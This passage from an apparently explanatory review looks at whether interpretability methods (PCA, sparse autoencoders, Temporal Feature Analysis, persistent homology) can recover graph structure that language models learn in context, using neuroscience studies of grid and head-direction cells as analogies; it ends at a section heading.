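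Results differed for yes-or-no questions such as "Is Beth's mother Alice?", which a model can answer by finding the roles of both names and comparing them, without translating a role back into a name. Gemma-3-27B answered such questions almost as well even when none of the values contained information about names. Editing the keys of the name-to-role pairs, however, made the model accept both that Daisy was Beth's mother and that Beth was Daisy's daughter.

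Some edits had unexpected effects in the settings for speed and compass directions. The researchers suspect that pairs outside the selected set contained conflicting information. They also stress that their description of roles, links and translations is approximate. The description resembles a classical symbol-processing program, which applies rules to arrangements of symbols, but they suspect that cognitive systems get much of their flexibility by departing from such a description.

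### Why stated relations are easier than a walk

These successes don't contradict the failures on random walks. Unlike the walk "apple bird milk", a sentence such as "Alice has daughter Beth" states which two people are linked, what the relation is and which way it goes. Training text also contains many sentences like it.

The number of nodes also differs (three compared with 16 or more). But size alone can't explain the failures with the walk, because the models in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* did much better on a grid of the same size when the prompt listed each word's coordinates.

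The number of relations in a prompt could affect how a model stores them. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists of statements such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and asked who loved what. Earlier experiments with two or three statements had suggested that a model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. With 20 statements, this method worked well only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's predictions, and many of the other predictions were answers from nearby statements.

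The models compensated by using the word in the question to find its partner, or by using a pointer that led directly to the answer word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a formula that combines these two methods with place in the list, and its predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.95 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. Using place in the list alone scored about 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely. If the roles in the family experiments are labels for order of mention, they might blur in the same way in a prompt about 20 people, and the model might then need another way to follow the links.

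### A map that has no shape in a plot

The methods used on the word grid look for nodes that are close together in the activations when they are close together on the graph. A model that stores links doesn't need this. Take the six-node ring again and give each node a role label, $r_1,\dots,r_6$, with all the labels perpendicular and of length one. The links can be stored separately in a matrix,

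$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{6} (r_{i-1} + r_{i+1})\,r_i^{\top},$$

where the numbering wraps around, so that node 6 comes before node 1. Multiplying by $L$ looks up a node's neighbours. For node 1, it gives $Lr_1 = r_6 + r_2$. Multiplying again gives $L^2r_1 = 2r_1 + r_3 + r_5$, which contains the two nodes that are two steps away, plus node 1 itself, which a walk can return to by two routes. The matrix therefore contains the whole ring and can be used to work out relations that nobody stored.

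The label vectors do not encode the ring. Every pair is at a squared distance of 2, so the Dirichlet energy is 24 for the true ring and for any other ring through the same six nodes. PCA does not favour any plane over another. An analyst who examined only these vectors would conclude that the model had no map. The keys and values of attention heads can serve the same function as $L$ if a key contains a node and its value contains the node's neighbours.

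Real role labels may not be perpendicular. Feng and Steinhardt found that the closer two binding vectors are, the more easily the model confuses them. If the labels for order of mention lie along a line, a plot could show people in a sequence that reflects only the order in which the text introduced them.

For random walks, too, the map-like picture may be separate from the links used for prediction. An induction circuit also stores a kind of link in its keys and values. Removing the leading induction heads made predictions on the word grid much worse but left the grid visible in the plot. A search limited to word averages could therefore find a map-like picture but miss the links behind many of the predictions.

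Looking for links means examining individual words, including relation words such as "daughter", and testing what their keys and values lead to. In the mosaic experiments, the name-to-role pairs were concentrated at the names and the words right after them, so averaging over the names alone would miss part of the signal. Qin and colleagues wrote the sentences, so they knew which words to exchange and which questions would expose a link. A method for recovering unknown structure would have to identify those words and questions on its own.

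## Can feature-extraction methods recover the structure unaided?

Training a probe requires labels, so someone who doesn't know what structure a prompt contains can't train one to find it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require labels, and researchers have used them to find features that match a hidden game board, a maze or a reward signal. But those researchers picked out the matching features using a board, maze or signal they already knew. In a 2025 comparison on the word grid, SAEs showed the layout only partly, while a new method that also uses earlier activations showed it clearly.

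### Rebuilding an activation from a dictionary

An SAE describes an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of coefficients $f$, which its decoder uses to rebuild $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no coefficient is negative. Each column of $D$ is one direction of length one, and there are usually many more directions than $x$ has dimensions. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to make the following quantity small across a large number of activations:

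$$\lVert x - Df \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k.$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest coefficients.

Suppose $x = (3, 4)$ and the dictionary has three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The coefficients $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 5)$ both rebuild $x$ exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first set has a penalty of 0.7 and the second a penalty of 0.5, so training favours using only the third direction, which is parallel to $x$. The best coefficients are $(0, 0, 4.95)$, because reducing 5 to 4.95 lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error.

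Researchers call the dictionary's directions features. Nobody specifies in advance what each feature should mean. A person or another language model interprets it afterwards, usually by reading the passages where its coefficient is highest.

### Why a dictionary might miss a graph

Researchers normally train an SAE once, on general text, and then leave its dictionary unchanged. Ordinary documents don't place "milk" next to "sand" on a grid, so the dictionary is unlikely to contain a direction for that arrangement. Training on other word grids might not help either. When Ransome moved the same words to new places, the directions that formed the grid were largely unrelated to the earlier ones, so there may be no lasting "top row" direction for an SAE to learn. A fixed dictionary can still describe new activations by combining old features, but the result may be hard to interpret.

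An SAE also processes each activation separately. The activation for "milk" already contains information from the context, so its SAE coefficients can reflect the walk. But the SAE can't compare it with earlier activations to separate the walk's contribution from the usual meaning of "milk".

The third difficulty is that a graph consists of relations between nodes. One feature might indicate that the current word is "milk" and another that it is "sand", but neither indicates that the two are linked. To get a graph, researchers have to add a step that relates the coefficients at different tokens, as Dedieu and colleagues did when they counted transitions between the discrete codes in their bottleneck.

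Defenders of SAEs can reply that several features active together can preserve the graph's geometry, even if no single feature contains the graph. Suppose the word averages for a ring of six form a regular hexagon in a plane. An SAE that may use two features at once can rebuild all six points from three directions 120° apart. The coefficients, in order around the ring, are $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,1,1)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,0,1)$. An SAE limited to one feature at a time needs six directions, one for each node. The table shows the squared distances between the coefficients of two nodes.

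| Steps apart on the ring | Up to two features at once | One feature at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

When two features can be active at once, PCA on the coefficients produces a regular hexagon. But each feature is active at three consecutive nodes, so an analyst reading the features one by one would see three short lists of unrelated words and probably not suspect a ring.

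When only one feature is active at a time, the coefficients don't show the ring. But the six directions in the dictionary still form a hexagon, so multiplying the coefficients by $D$ recovers the ring. An analyst who looks only at an SAE's coefficients can therefore conclude that it has lost a structure that is still present in the rebuilt activations. Both of these dictionaries happened to contain directions that suited the ring, but a dictionary learned from general text may not.

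### The objection to independent tokens

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAEs are poorly suited to language because their training treats tokens as independent. They read the training objective as a piece of Bayesian statistics, in which the squared error measures how well the coefficients explain the activations and the penalty expresses what one expected of the coefficients beforehand. If $R(f_t)$ is the penalty at token $t$, the total penalty is a sum over tokens. A sum in the exponent becomes a product, so the prior expectation is

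$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\lambda R(f_t)\right).$$

Under this prior, the features active at one token are independent of those active at the next, and the number of active features has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

Real activations behave differently. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, Lubana and colleagues estimated that the activations at each position spread over more directions as the text went on. When they shuffled the positions within each text, the number of directions stayed nearly constant. They also found that the preceding 500 activations could account for up to 80% of the variance of the next one. Some of that is automatic, since 500 random directions would account for about 22% of an evenly spread vector with Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, but the rest reflects dependence on context.

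The mismatch is a good reason to try other methods, but it doesn't show that an SAE can't represent context, because a prior is a starting expectation that the data can override. If the activations at ten consecutive tokens share a component, the encoder can make the same feature active at all ten, even though the objective doesn't reward this consistency.

A second argument comes from a proof by Lubana and colleagues. If an SAE may use no more features than the number of dimensions in which the activations vary locally, it must give some nearly identical activations different sets of active features, even when its error is low. The hexagon with one feature active at a time is a simple example. But an SAE can still preserve the geometry when these sets differ. With two features active at a time, neighbouring nodes also have different sets, but they share a feature, so the coefficients preserve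 the ring.

### Splitting an activation into predictable and new parts

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, separates the part of an activation that earlier activations can account for from the part that is new. It writes the activation at token $t$ as

$$x_t \approx D(p_t + n_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the predictive code, $n_t$ is the novel code and both use the same dictionary.

To compute $p_t$, the analyser first encodes the current activation and all earlier ones with the dictionary and a ReLU. An attention layer then compares the current encoding with the earlier ones and mixes the earlier ones together, giving more weight to those that match. Leaving out a linear map, and with $v_s$ for the encoding at token $s$, this is

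$$p_t = \sum_{s<t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s,$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ts}$ are positive and add up to 1. The analyser subtracts $Dp_t$ from the activation and passes what is left through an ordinary sparse encoder to get $n_t$. Training minimises the error of the complete reconstruction plus a penalty on $n_t$ alone, so the predictive code may use as many features as it needs.

As a small example without the dictionary, suppose two equally weighted earlier activations are $(2, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$. Their average is $(3, 0)$. If the current activation is $(3, 1)$, the predictable part is $(3, 0)$ and the new part is $(0, 1)$.

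The "predictable" part of the current activation $x_t$ is the part that a suitable mixture of earlier activations can reproduce. The analyser uses $x_t$ itself to select which earlier activations to mix, so it is not forecasting $x_t$ from the past alone.

Lubana and colleagues trained an analyser and three types of SAE, each on a billion activations from general text. On web text, the analyser and the best SAE had the same normalised error (0.139) and explained the same share of variance (79%). Any advantage the analyser has on the word grid therefore doesn't come from reconstructing activations more accurately in general.

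The predictive part made up about three-quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance on its own, while the novel part explained about 65%. Much of the predictive part therefore seems to be shared by many tokens, and the novel part contains most of what distinguishes one token from another.

### The test on a word grid

For the graph-tracing test, Lubana and colleagues placed nine random words on a 3-by-3 grid and gave Gemma-2-2B a walk of 500 tokens. The grid has 12 links, so the walk crossed each about 21 times in each direction. The researchers took activations from around the middle of the model (the paper gives both layer 12 and layer 15), computed the SAE coefficients and the analyser's two codes, and used PCA to plot each.

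The predictive code showed the grid clearly, while the SAEs and the novel code showed it only partly. Results on Llama-3.1-8B looked similar, but its SAEs had not finished training, and the researchers present those results only as a rough check.

The comparison is visual. The paper gives no Dirichlet energy or distance correlation for the codes, so we can't tell how much worse the SAEs did. It also compares coefficients rather than reconstructed activations. As the hexagon shows, a shape missing from the coefficients can reappear once the SAE multiplies them by its dictionary. Plotting the reconstructed activations would show whether the SAEs had discarded the grid or only stored it in a less convenient form.

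The choice of SAE also matters. Lubana and colleagues first tried SAEs trained by other groups, but the results varied greatly depending on the source, so they trained their own. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result may not hold for every SAE.

They also tested whether the codes affect the model's predictions. At the end of a walk, they replaced the last word's position in the plotted plane with that of a target word, and checked whether the model then predicted the target's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine words when they edited the predictive code and for none when they edited an SAE's coefficients. According to the main text, no other code allowed such edits, but according to the appendix, editing the novel code also worked for two of the four words. As in the similar experiment by Park and colleagues, the edits may have changed the word's apparent identity as well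 as its place.

The analyser was never given the grid, but the researchers used their knowledge of it in several later steps. They knew that the nine words were the nodes and that the structure was a grid. They chose whichever pair of principal components, the first and second or the second and third, showed the grid better. They also needed each target's true neighbours to judge the edits. Learning the codes met the definition of recovery, but reading the grid from them did not, because that step relied on already knowing the structure.

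Plain PCA on the raw activations also recovered the grid, so this test doesn't show that the analyser can find anything a simpler method would miss. The rearranged weekdays would be a harder test, because there PCA put the ordinary calendar ahead of the new ring. If the predictive code put the new ring first, it would have separated structure learned in the prompt from structure learned in training.

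### Could the analyser build the grid itself?

The predictive code is a mixture of earlier activations, and mixing neighbours is enough to produce a grid from random vectors. A clear grid in this code might therefore come partly from the analyser.

Suppose the activation at each word records the word and its predecessor, but not in a grid shape. The analyser's attention layer could then work like an induction head. From the current "milk", it could find earlier tokens that record "milk" as their predecessor, which are all neighbours of "milk", and average them. Words that share neighbours would then get more similar codes, and PCA would show the grid. The analyser would have built that grid itself from information in the activations.

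One way to check would be to train an analyser on an early layer, where activations already contain information about the preceding word but PCA does not yet show the grid. If the predictive code still showed the grid there, its appearance in later layers would be weaker evidence that the model had arranged the words itself.

A similar concern applies to the experiments on stories. Lubana and colleagues split the activations over each story into slowly and quickly changing parts, and measured how similar each part was to the codes, with a maximum score of 1. The predictive code scored 0.75 on the slow part and 0.18 on the fast part, while the SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 and 0.54. They conclude that the predictive code picks out slow context that SAEs largely miss. But an average over many earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever those tokens contain, so a moving average of the raw activations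 would be a useful comparison.

How well the method works may also depend on the layer. In layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, the predictive part did not come to dominate during training as it had in the middle layers. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context the model no longer needs for its next prediction. But Park and colleagues plotted their clear word grid from the same depth of the same model, so some structure learned in the prompt is evidently still there. An analyser that works best in the middle layers might not separate it well.

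The conference version of *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) renames the method a Temporal SAE. Its main text keeps the experiments on stories and ambiguous sentences but leaves out the word grid. The evidence that the method recovers a graph learned in context therefore still comes mainly from the plots and edits in the 2025 version.

### Boards and mazes with known answers

Researchers had earlier tested SAEs on small models trained for a single task, where the correct structure was known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts list only moves, but the position of every piece can be worked out from the rules. The researchers could therefore check whether a feature was active exactly when,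 say, a knight stood on a particular square. The SAEs learned their features without labels, and the researchers then used the true board positions to match features to facts about the board.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to a graph. They trained two transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million weights, on mazes of up to 6 by 6 squares placed on a 7-by-7 board. The prompt lists the open connections between squares in random order, with a semicolon after each, then gives a start and a goal. The models had to write out the path. One solved 96.6% of mazes and the other 94.3%.

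Attention heads in the first layer copied the names of the two connected squares to the semicolon that followed them. The models therefore stored the structure as links, as in the family experiments. Spies and colleagues then trained SAEs on the activations after that layer. Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions left the models' behaviour unchanged, so the SAEs had kept the information the models used.

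Finding the relevant features was harder. The researchers first compared the active features in mazes with and without a particular connection. This worked for only some connections, because adding a connection can also change the solution path and the features that represent that path. They then trained decision trees to predict from the features whether each connection was present, and noted which features the trees used. In the model with rotary position encoding, each connection had its own feature, while the other model used two features per connection, one of which was active at semicolons in general.

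The choice of features therefore relied on the true mazes, even though the dictionary did not. An analyst without the mazes would have had the same features but no list of connections to match them to, and might have dismissed the general semicolon feature as punctuation, missing half of the code in the second model.

Switching individual features on or off changed the paths the models wrote, as though the maze had changed. Switching a connection on worked better than switching one off. This is good evidence that the models use the features, and it depends less on how the researchers chose those features.

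The success may not carry over to the word grid, because the maze models used the same board throughout training. A 7-by-7 board has only 84 possible links between neighbouring squares, and each meant the same thing in every maze, so a dictionary could include a feature for each link. In a word grid, any two words could be linked, and even 10,000 words form about 50 million pairs, far too many for each to have its own feature. A general model would have to represent a new link by combining features, and the analyst would have to work out which combinations to look for.

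### Matching features to a learning signal

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, applied SAEs to a general language model, Llama 3 70B. They asked whether the model learns from rewards in its prompt in the way that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms do. These algorithms estimate a Q-value for each available action, which is the total future reward that the action should lead to, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, they compute a temporal-difference error:

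$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ is the discount. Suppose a learner expects a total reward of 2 from going left. It goes left, receives no reward and arrives in a situation it values at 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $0 + 4.5 - 2 = 2.5$, so the learner should raise its estimate for going left.

The researchers trained a separate SAE for each of the model's 80 layers and for each experiment. This partly avoids the problem of a fixed dictionary, because the SAEs learned from the same kind of prompt the researchers wanted to explain. It also means someone has to decide in advance which prompts to collect.

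In the first task, the model made two left-or-right choices per round and received a reward only after the second. Over 100 runs of 30 rounds, it did better than chance and often found the best pair of choices. A Q-learning algorithm described its choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards. The SAEs learned their features from 18,000 activations at each layer without being given any errors or values. Demircan and colleagues then correlated these features with the temporal-difference errors of the fitted Q-learning algorithm. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so it shared about a third of its variation with the error.

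Setting this feature to zero made the model earn less and made its choices less like those of a Q-learner. Removing the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the error did not make the choices less like a Q-learner's. This control is fairly weak, because a feature can have a low correlation by being almost always inactive, and removing such a feature changes very little. A feature that was active equally often but unrelated to the error would be a fairer comparison.

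The second task used a 5-by-5 grid, but the researchers looked for features that represented values, not the layout. Fifty Q-learning agents had learned to reach a goal, and Llama predicted their next moves from their observations, actions and rewards. It predicted worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones, so it was not relying on the sequence of actions alone. The researchers chose four features, from four layers, that had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agents' temporal-difference errors. Setting these to zero clearly reduced accuracy, while removing the least correlated features from the same layers made little difference.

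In both tasks, the errors came from an algorithm whose internal values the researchers could calculate. Without those calculations, an analyst would have had 80 dictionaries of features and no reason to select these few. The interventions show that the selected features affect behaviour, but not how anyone would have found them otherwise.

### A graph without rewards

The third task comes closest to graph tracing. Demircan and colleagues used a graph with three communities of five nodes, each linked to the others by a few of its nodes. They gave the nodes random names and had Llama predict the next node in random walks of 401 observations, repeating this 20 times. Accuracy reached its ceiling after about 100 transitions. By then each node had appeared about seven times on average, so an induction circuit could have made the predictions.

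A two-dimensional plot of the model's node representations came to resemble the graph over successive layers. From the middle layers on, a linear probe could identify the nodes that linked communities. Neither result used the SAEs, and the probe needed labels for the linking nodes.

The researchers then compared the SAE features with the successor representation. An algorithm can learn this table of expected visits with the same kind of error as before, except that visits take the place of rewards. After a step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the error is

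$$\delta = \mathbf{1}_{s_t} + \gamma M(s_{t+1}, :) - M(s_t, :),$$

where $M(s, :)$ is the row for node $s$ and $\mathbf{1}_{s_t}$ counts the visit to the current node. Some SAE features correlated strongly with the successor representation and with these errors. Demircan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learns graphs in a similar way to how it learns from rewards.

Here too, the SAEs found the features without labels, but the researchers needed the true graph to calculate the successor representation and identify the features that matched it. The match is also hard to interpret, because much simpler features can correlate with the successor representation. For example, on the ring of six nodes with $\gamma = 0.9$, a feature that is active only when the current word is the one at node 1 contains no information about the links. Yet its correlation with the expected number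 of visits to node 1 is 0.89, because a walk visits node 1 most often when it starts there. If each node's vector also includes half of each neighbour's vector, the feature is half as active at the two neighbouring nodes, and the correlation rises to 0.98.

A model that recognises words and blends neighbours could therefore closely match the successor representation without ever computing temporal-difference errors. A better test would compare nodes that the successor representation distinguishes but blending does not. On the six-node ring, one round of blending leaves the feature for node 1 inactive at nodes two and three steps away, whereas expected visits to node 1 are about 11% higher from two steps away than from three. A feature that reproduced this difference would encode more than a word and its immediate neighbours, although repeated blending over several layers could also produce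 the difference.

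## How can recovery be checked when the structure is unknown?

Researchers have usually judged an extraction correct because it matched a graph they already had. Park and colleagues recognised the word grid in their plot because they had designed the grid themselves, and they needed its links to calculate Dirichlet energy. Nobody has such a graph for what a model picks up from an ordinary document, so checking an extraction this way would require already knowing the structure researchers want to find.

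Testing a method on a known structure is fair if researchers use the answer only to grade the result. Similarly, people can test a metal detector on buried coins as long as the operator doesn't know where they are. Many experiments on language models don't meet this condition because the researchers also used the answer to guide their search.

| Method | What the researchers supplied | What remained open |
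|---|---|---|
| Word averages with PCA | which words are nodes, the layer, which components to plot, the links drawn on the plot | where each word falls in the plot |
| Dirichlet energy | which words are nodes, the layer, the complete graph | how well the word averages fit that graph |
| Probe for links | the layer, examples labelled as linked or unlinked | whether the same property can be decoded in new cases |
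| Mosaic experiment | the prompts, which tokens to exchange, the rival hypotheses, the questions | which hypothesis the answers match |
| Sparse features matched to known labels | the training text, the layer, the true board, maze or learning signal | which directions the dictionary contains |

The choice of layer and components gives an analyst many plots to pick from. A model with 32 layers, and ten ways of pairing the first five components, gives 320 possible plots. If each plot had a 1% chance of resembling some familiar shape by accident, and the plots were independent, the chance of at least one accidental resemblance would be 96%. Neighbouring layers produce similar plots, so the real figure would be lower, but an analyst who picks the best-looking plot still can't treat it as if it were the only one. A simple precaution is to choose the layer and components on one set of prompts and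 then keep them fixed for new prompts with different graphs.

### One grid against all possible graphs

Suppose an analyst nominates a particular 4-by-4 grid and wants to know whether it fits the activations better than chance. There are 16! ways to put sixteen words on sixteen squares. Rotating or mirroring the grid leaves the links unchanged, and there are eight such symmetries, so the number of distinct placements is

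$$\frac{16!}{8} = 2{,}615{,}348{,}736{,}000,$$

or about 2.6 trillion. A permutation test samples from these. The analyst keeps the activations fixed, shuffles the words over the grid thousands of times, and calculates the Dirichlet energy each time. If none of 9,999 shuffles has an energy as low as the nominated grid's, the p-value is 1 in 10,000. This is strong evidence that the activations have something to do with that grid.

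The same test is useless for very small graphs. Four words can form a ring in only three ways, depending on which word is opposite word A. A random guess is therefore right one time in three, and no permutation test can give a p-value below 1/3.

| Structure | Distinct placements of its words |
|---|---|
| Ring of 4 | 3 |
| Ring of 6 | 60 |
| 3-by-3 grid | 45,360 |
| Ring of 10 | 181,440 |
| 4-by-4 grid | about 2.6 trillion |

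Even a very low p-value doesn't show that the nominated grid is correct. Suppose the word averages lie exactly on a grid with a spacing of one unit. The true grid has an energy of 48, because it has 24 links and the formula counts each twice. If the analyst nominates a grid in which "milk" and "sand" are swapped, six of its 24 links are wrong. Its energy is still only 68, while random placements average 256, so the wrong grid would easily pass the test.

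The permutation test also assumes that the structure is a 4-by-4 grid. Sixteen nodes form 120 pairs, and each pair can be linked or not, so there are $2^{120}$ possible graphs, or about $10^{36}$. Even if an analyst knew that there were 24 links, about $10^{25}$ graphs would remain. The test compares one proposed graph with rearrangements of itself and does not search the rest.

But an analyst doesn't have to try all these graphs. In the blending example from the discussion of copying, each word's vector has the average of its neighbours' vectors added to it. If the original vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the squared distance after blending is between 1.17 and 1.5 for words linked on the grid and at least 2.22 for all other pairs. An analyst who sorted the 120 distances and cut the list at its widest gap would recover all 24 links without knowing the grid.

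That would count as recovery, but the example involves no language model, and nothing in it infers a grid. So even if an analyst finds the right graph without help, that doesn't show that the model inferred it. Real activations are also noisier, and the widest gap may not fall between linked and unlinked words.

### Finding a shape by its holes

Neuroscientists have had some success in finding structure without specifying it in advance. In 2019, researchers analyzed recordings from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, in seven mice. The recordings included head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the animal's head points in a particular direction. The researchers found that the activity formed a ring, without selecting cells by their response to direction or using the measured head angle to find the shape. They then assigned each moment a position around the ring. Once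 they had chosen a starting point and a direction of rotation, these positions closely matched the direction the mouse was facing.

They identified the ring using persistent homology. The firing rates of all the cells at a given moment define a point in a space with one dimension per cell. The analyst joins every pair of points that are within some distance $r$ of each other, then fills in every triangle whose three sides are all present, and likewise every larger group of points that are all joined. As $r$ grows, holes appear in the resulting shape and later fill in, and the analyst records the range of $r$ over which each hole lasts. Persistent cohomology, a closely related method, finds the same holes over the same ranges and is usually faster to compute.

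Six points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 show how this works. At $r = 1$, each point joins its two neighbours and a loop appears. At $r = 1.73$, points two steps apart also join, and the new triangles close the loop. These triangles also happen to enclose an empty space, so the analyst now counts a cavity, which disappears at $r = 2$ when opposite points join. The loop lasted for 0.73 and the cavity for 0.27. The usual rule is to trust the holes that last longest, which here correctly picks out the loop. The difference is clearer with more points. With ten on the same circle, the loop would last for 1.28.

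The analyst then compares the number of long-lasting holes with those of known shapes.

| Shape | Separate pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line or flat sheet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The table also shows why this method can't recover the word grid. If the sixteen word averages lie one unit apart on a grid, nine small square loops appear at $r = 1$ and all close at $r = 1.41$. The flat sheet that remains has no holes, so the method can't distinguish it from sixteen words in a line. If the words formed a ring, the method could find the loop, and their positions around it would then give their order.

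### A torus in the activity of grid cells

Grid cells belong to groups called modules. The cells in a module have firing lattices with the same spacing and orientation, so the whole module's activity repeats when a rat moves far enough in either of two directions along the lattice. A flat surface that wraps around in two directions is a torus, so theories of these cells had predicted that a module's activity would have this shape.

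*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) tested the prediction with persistent cohomology on six modules from three rats. While the rats searched an open arena for food, the activity of all six modules formed one piece with two long-lasting loops and one long-lasting cavity. To check whether this could be due to chance, the researchers shifted each cell's activity in time by a random amount, which keeps the cell's own firing pattern but destroys its coordination with the others. In 1,000 such shuffles, no hole lasted as long as those in the real data.

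The torus also appeared during rapid-eye-movement sleep in five modules and during slow-wave sleep in four. A sleeping rat isn't moving around the arena, so its current position can't explain the shape of the activity.

Gardner and colleagues calculated the holes without using the rat's position, but they did use it in several earlier steps. They used position to identify grid cells, and they left out periods when the rat was moving slowly. They reduced the data to six principal components, partly because later components were less related to position and partly because the torus was clearest with six. One module showed no torus in slow-wave sleep until they sorted its cells into three types by spike timing and analysed one type alone. These choices are sensible, but a researcher who wasn't expecting a torus might have made different ones.

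The work on head-direction cells has a similar weakness. The researchers showed the shape of the activity for all seven mice, but they did most of the detailed analysis on three, chosen because the recovered angle matched the measured one well. An analyst without the measured angle could not have chosen mice this way.

A list of holes doesn't identify a shape uniquely either. A hollow sphere with two separate rings attached has the same numbers of pieces, loops and cavities as a torus. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* explains that the holes do identify a shape if it is locally two-dimensional everywhere, has no edges or singular points, and is orientable, meaning that it has two distinct sides. The sphere with rings doesn't meet these conditions because the rings are one-dimensional. Gardner and colleagues did further checks because the holes alone can be ambiguous, and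 they describe their significance test as a heuristic because the statistics of such holes are not well established.

One of those checks tested whether the activity's position on the torus at each moment predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's actual position did, so it did not treat the rat's position as the correct answer. The torus position predicted firing better in five of the six modules. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers left the tested cell out of the calculation and took the torus coordinates from a different session. The researchers working on head direction had done something similar, and in two of the three mice they tested, the recovered angle explained the cells' firing clearly better than the measured angle. In both cases, the evidence for the recovered variable was that it predicted data that had not been used to calculate it.

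### When the method fails

Simulated data can show in advance how often a method of this kind will miss a structure. In *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021) simulated recordings from cells whose behaviour they had specified. About 20 idealised grid cells were enough to find the torus reliably, but with realistic noise it took about 80. The method failed when the grid spacing was larger than the enclosure, because the animal never visited a complete repeat of the pattern. When the cells differed too much, adding more of them no longer helped.

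They counted a run as successful if exactly two loops lay above the widest gap in the list of lifetimes. This rule is convenient, but there is always a widest gap, even in noise. An analyst using it on unknown data would need shuffles like Gardner and colleagues' to decide whether the data contain any structure.

When Kang and colleagues randomly mixed the activity of many cells, so that no single channel had a recognisable pattern, the method still found the torus about as often. This is encouraging for language models, because the dimensions of an activation may also be hard to interpret one at a time. But a prompt supplies far less suitable data. Gardner and colleagues calculated their holes from 1,200 moments of continuous movement, whereas the word grid gives sixteen averages, and the individual activations fall into separate clusters for different words.

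Finding a shape also doesn't explain what produces it. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) report that rhythms in neural activity play a key role in whether the torus appears. A real shape may therefore depend on something other than the feature that first suggested it.

### Who reads the map?

Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, object to the way researchers use cognitive maps as explanations. The title refers to the philosopher Fred Dretske's observation that a recipe for a cake can't include a cake, however small, as an ingredient. A map is useful only to someone who can read it, so a theory that explains navigation by putting a map in the brain must still explain how the brain reads it, which is much of what needed explaining. They argue that in practice the scientist both makes and reads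 the map, so the theory attributes to the brain what the scientist's own thinking does.

They also argue that a match between neural data and a task is weak evidence. The task contains the structure by definition, and researchers find the map by looking for activity that correlates with that structure. The temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, but few people would conclude that the brick represents the weather. Much of this applies to the word grid. The activations depend on a prompt that contains every link, so we should expect some measurement of them to correlate with the grid.

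The best reply to the point about correlation is that neural activity sometimes has structure that the task lacks. Gardner and colleagues point out that the floor of an arena is not a torus, so toroidal activity can't simply have inherited its shape from the space. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same two-dimensional structure in mice that could move in only one dimension, running on a wheel with their heads held still.

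Another reply is that researchers can change a language model's supposed map and observe its answers. In the mosaic experiments, replacing some activations changed which relations the model accepted, whereas warming a brick does not make anyone behave as though the weather had changed. The model's own later layers were using the information in those activations.

In those experiments, Qin and colleagues exchanged "Beth" and "Eve" to test how a model stores a single relation. The model also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, which they describe as unexpected, and they then had to compare three further explanations. Supplying the hypotheses in advance limited what the experiment could test, but it did not determine the results.

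Neither reply fully answers the objection about explanation. A torus in the activity of grid cells doesn't explain how a rat chooses a route. Guest and Martin ask researchers to specify the machinery that carries the representation and the computations it performs, not to give up cognitive maps. Unlike a plot of the word grid, Qin and colleagues' account of keys and values partly specifies these for three people in a family.

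Guest and Martin's practical criterion is that a model should work equally well whether a supporter or a disinterested person runs it. This criterion can also apply to extraction. If a method finds the grid only when the operator chooses the layer and the components, it relies on the operator's judgment.

### Checks that don't require the answer

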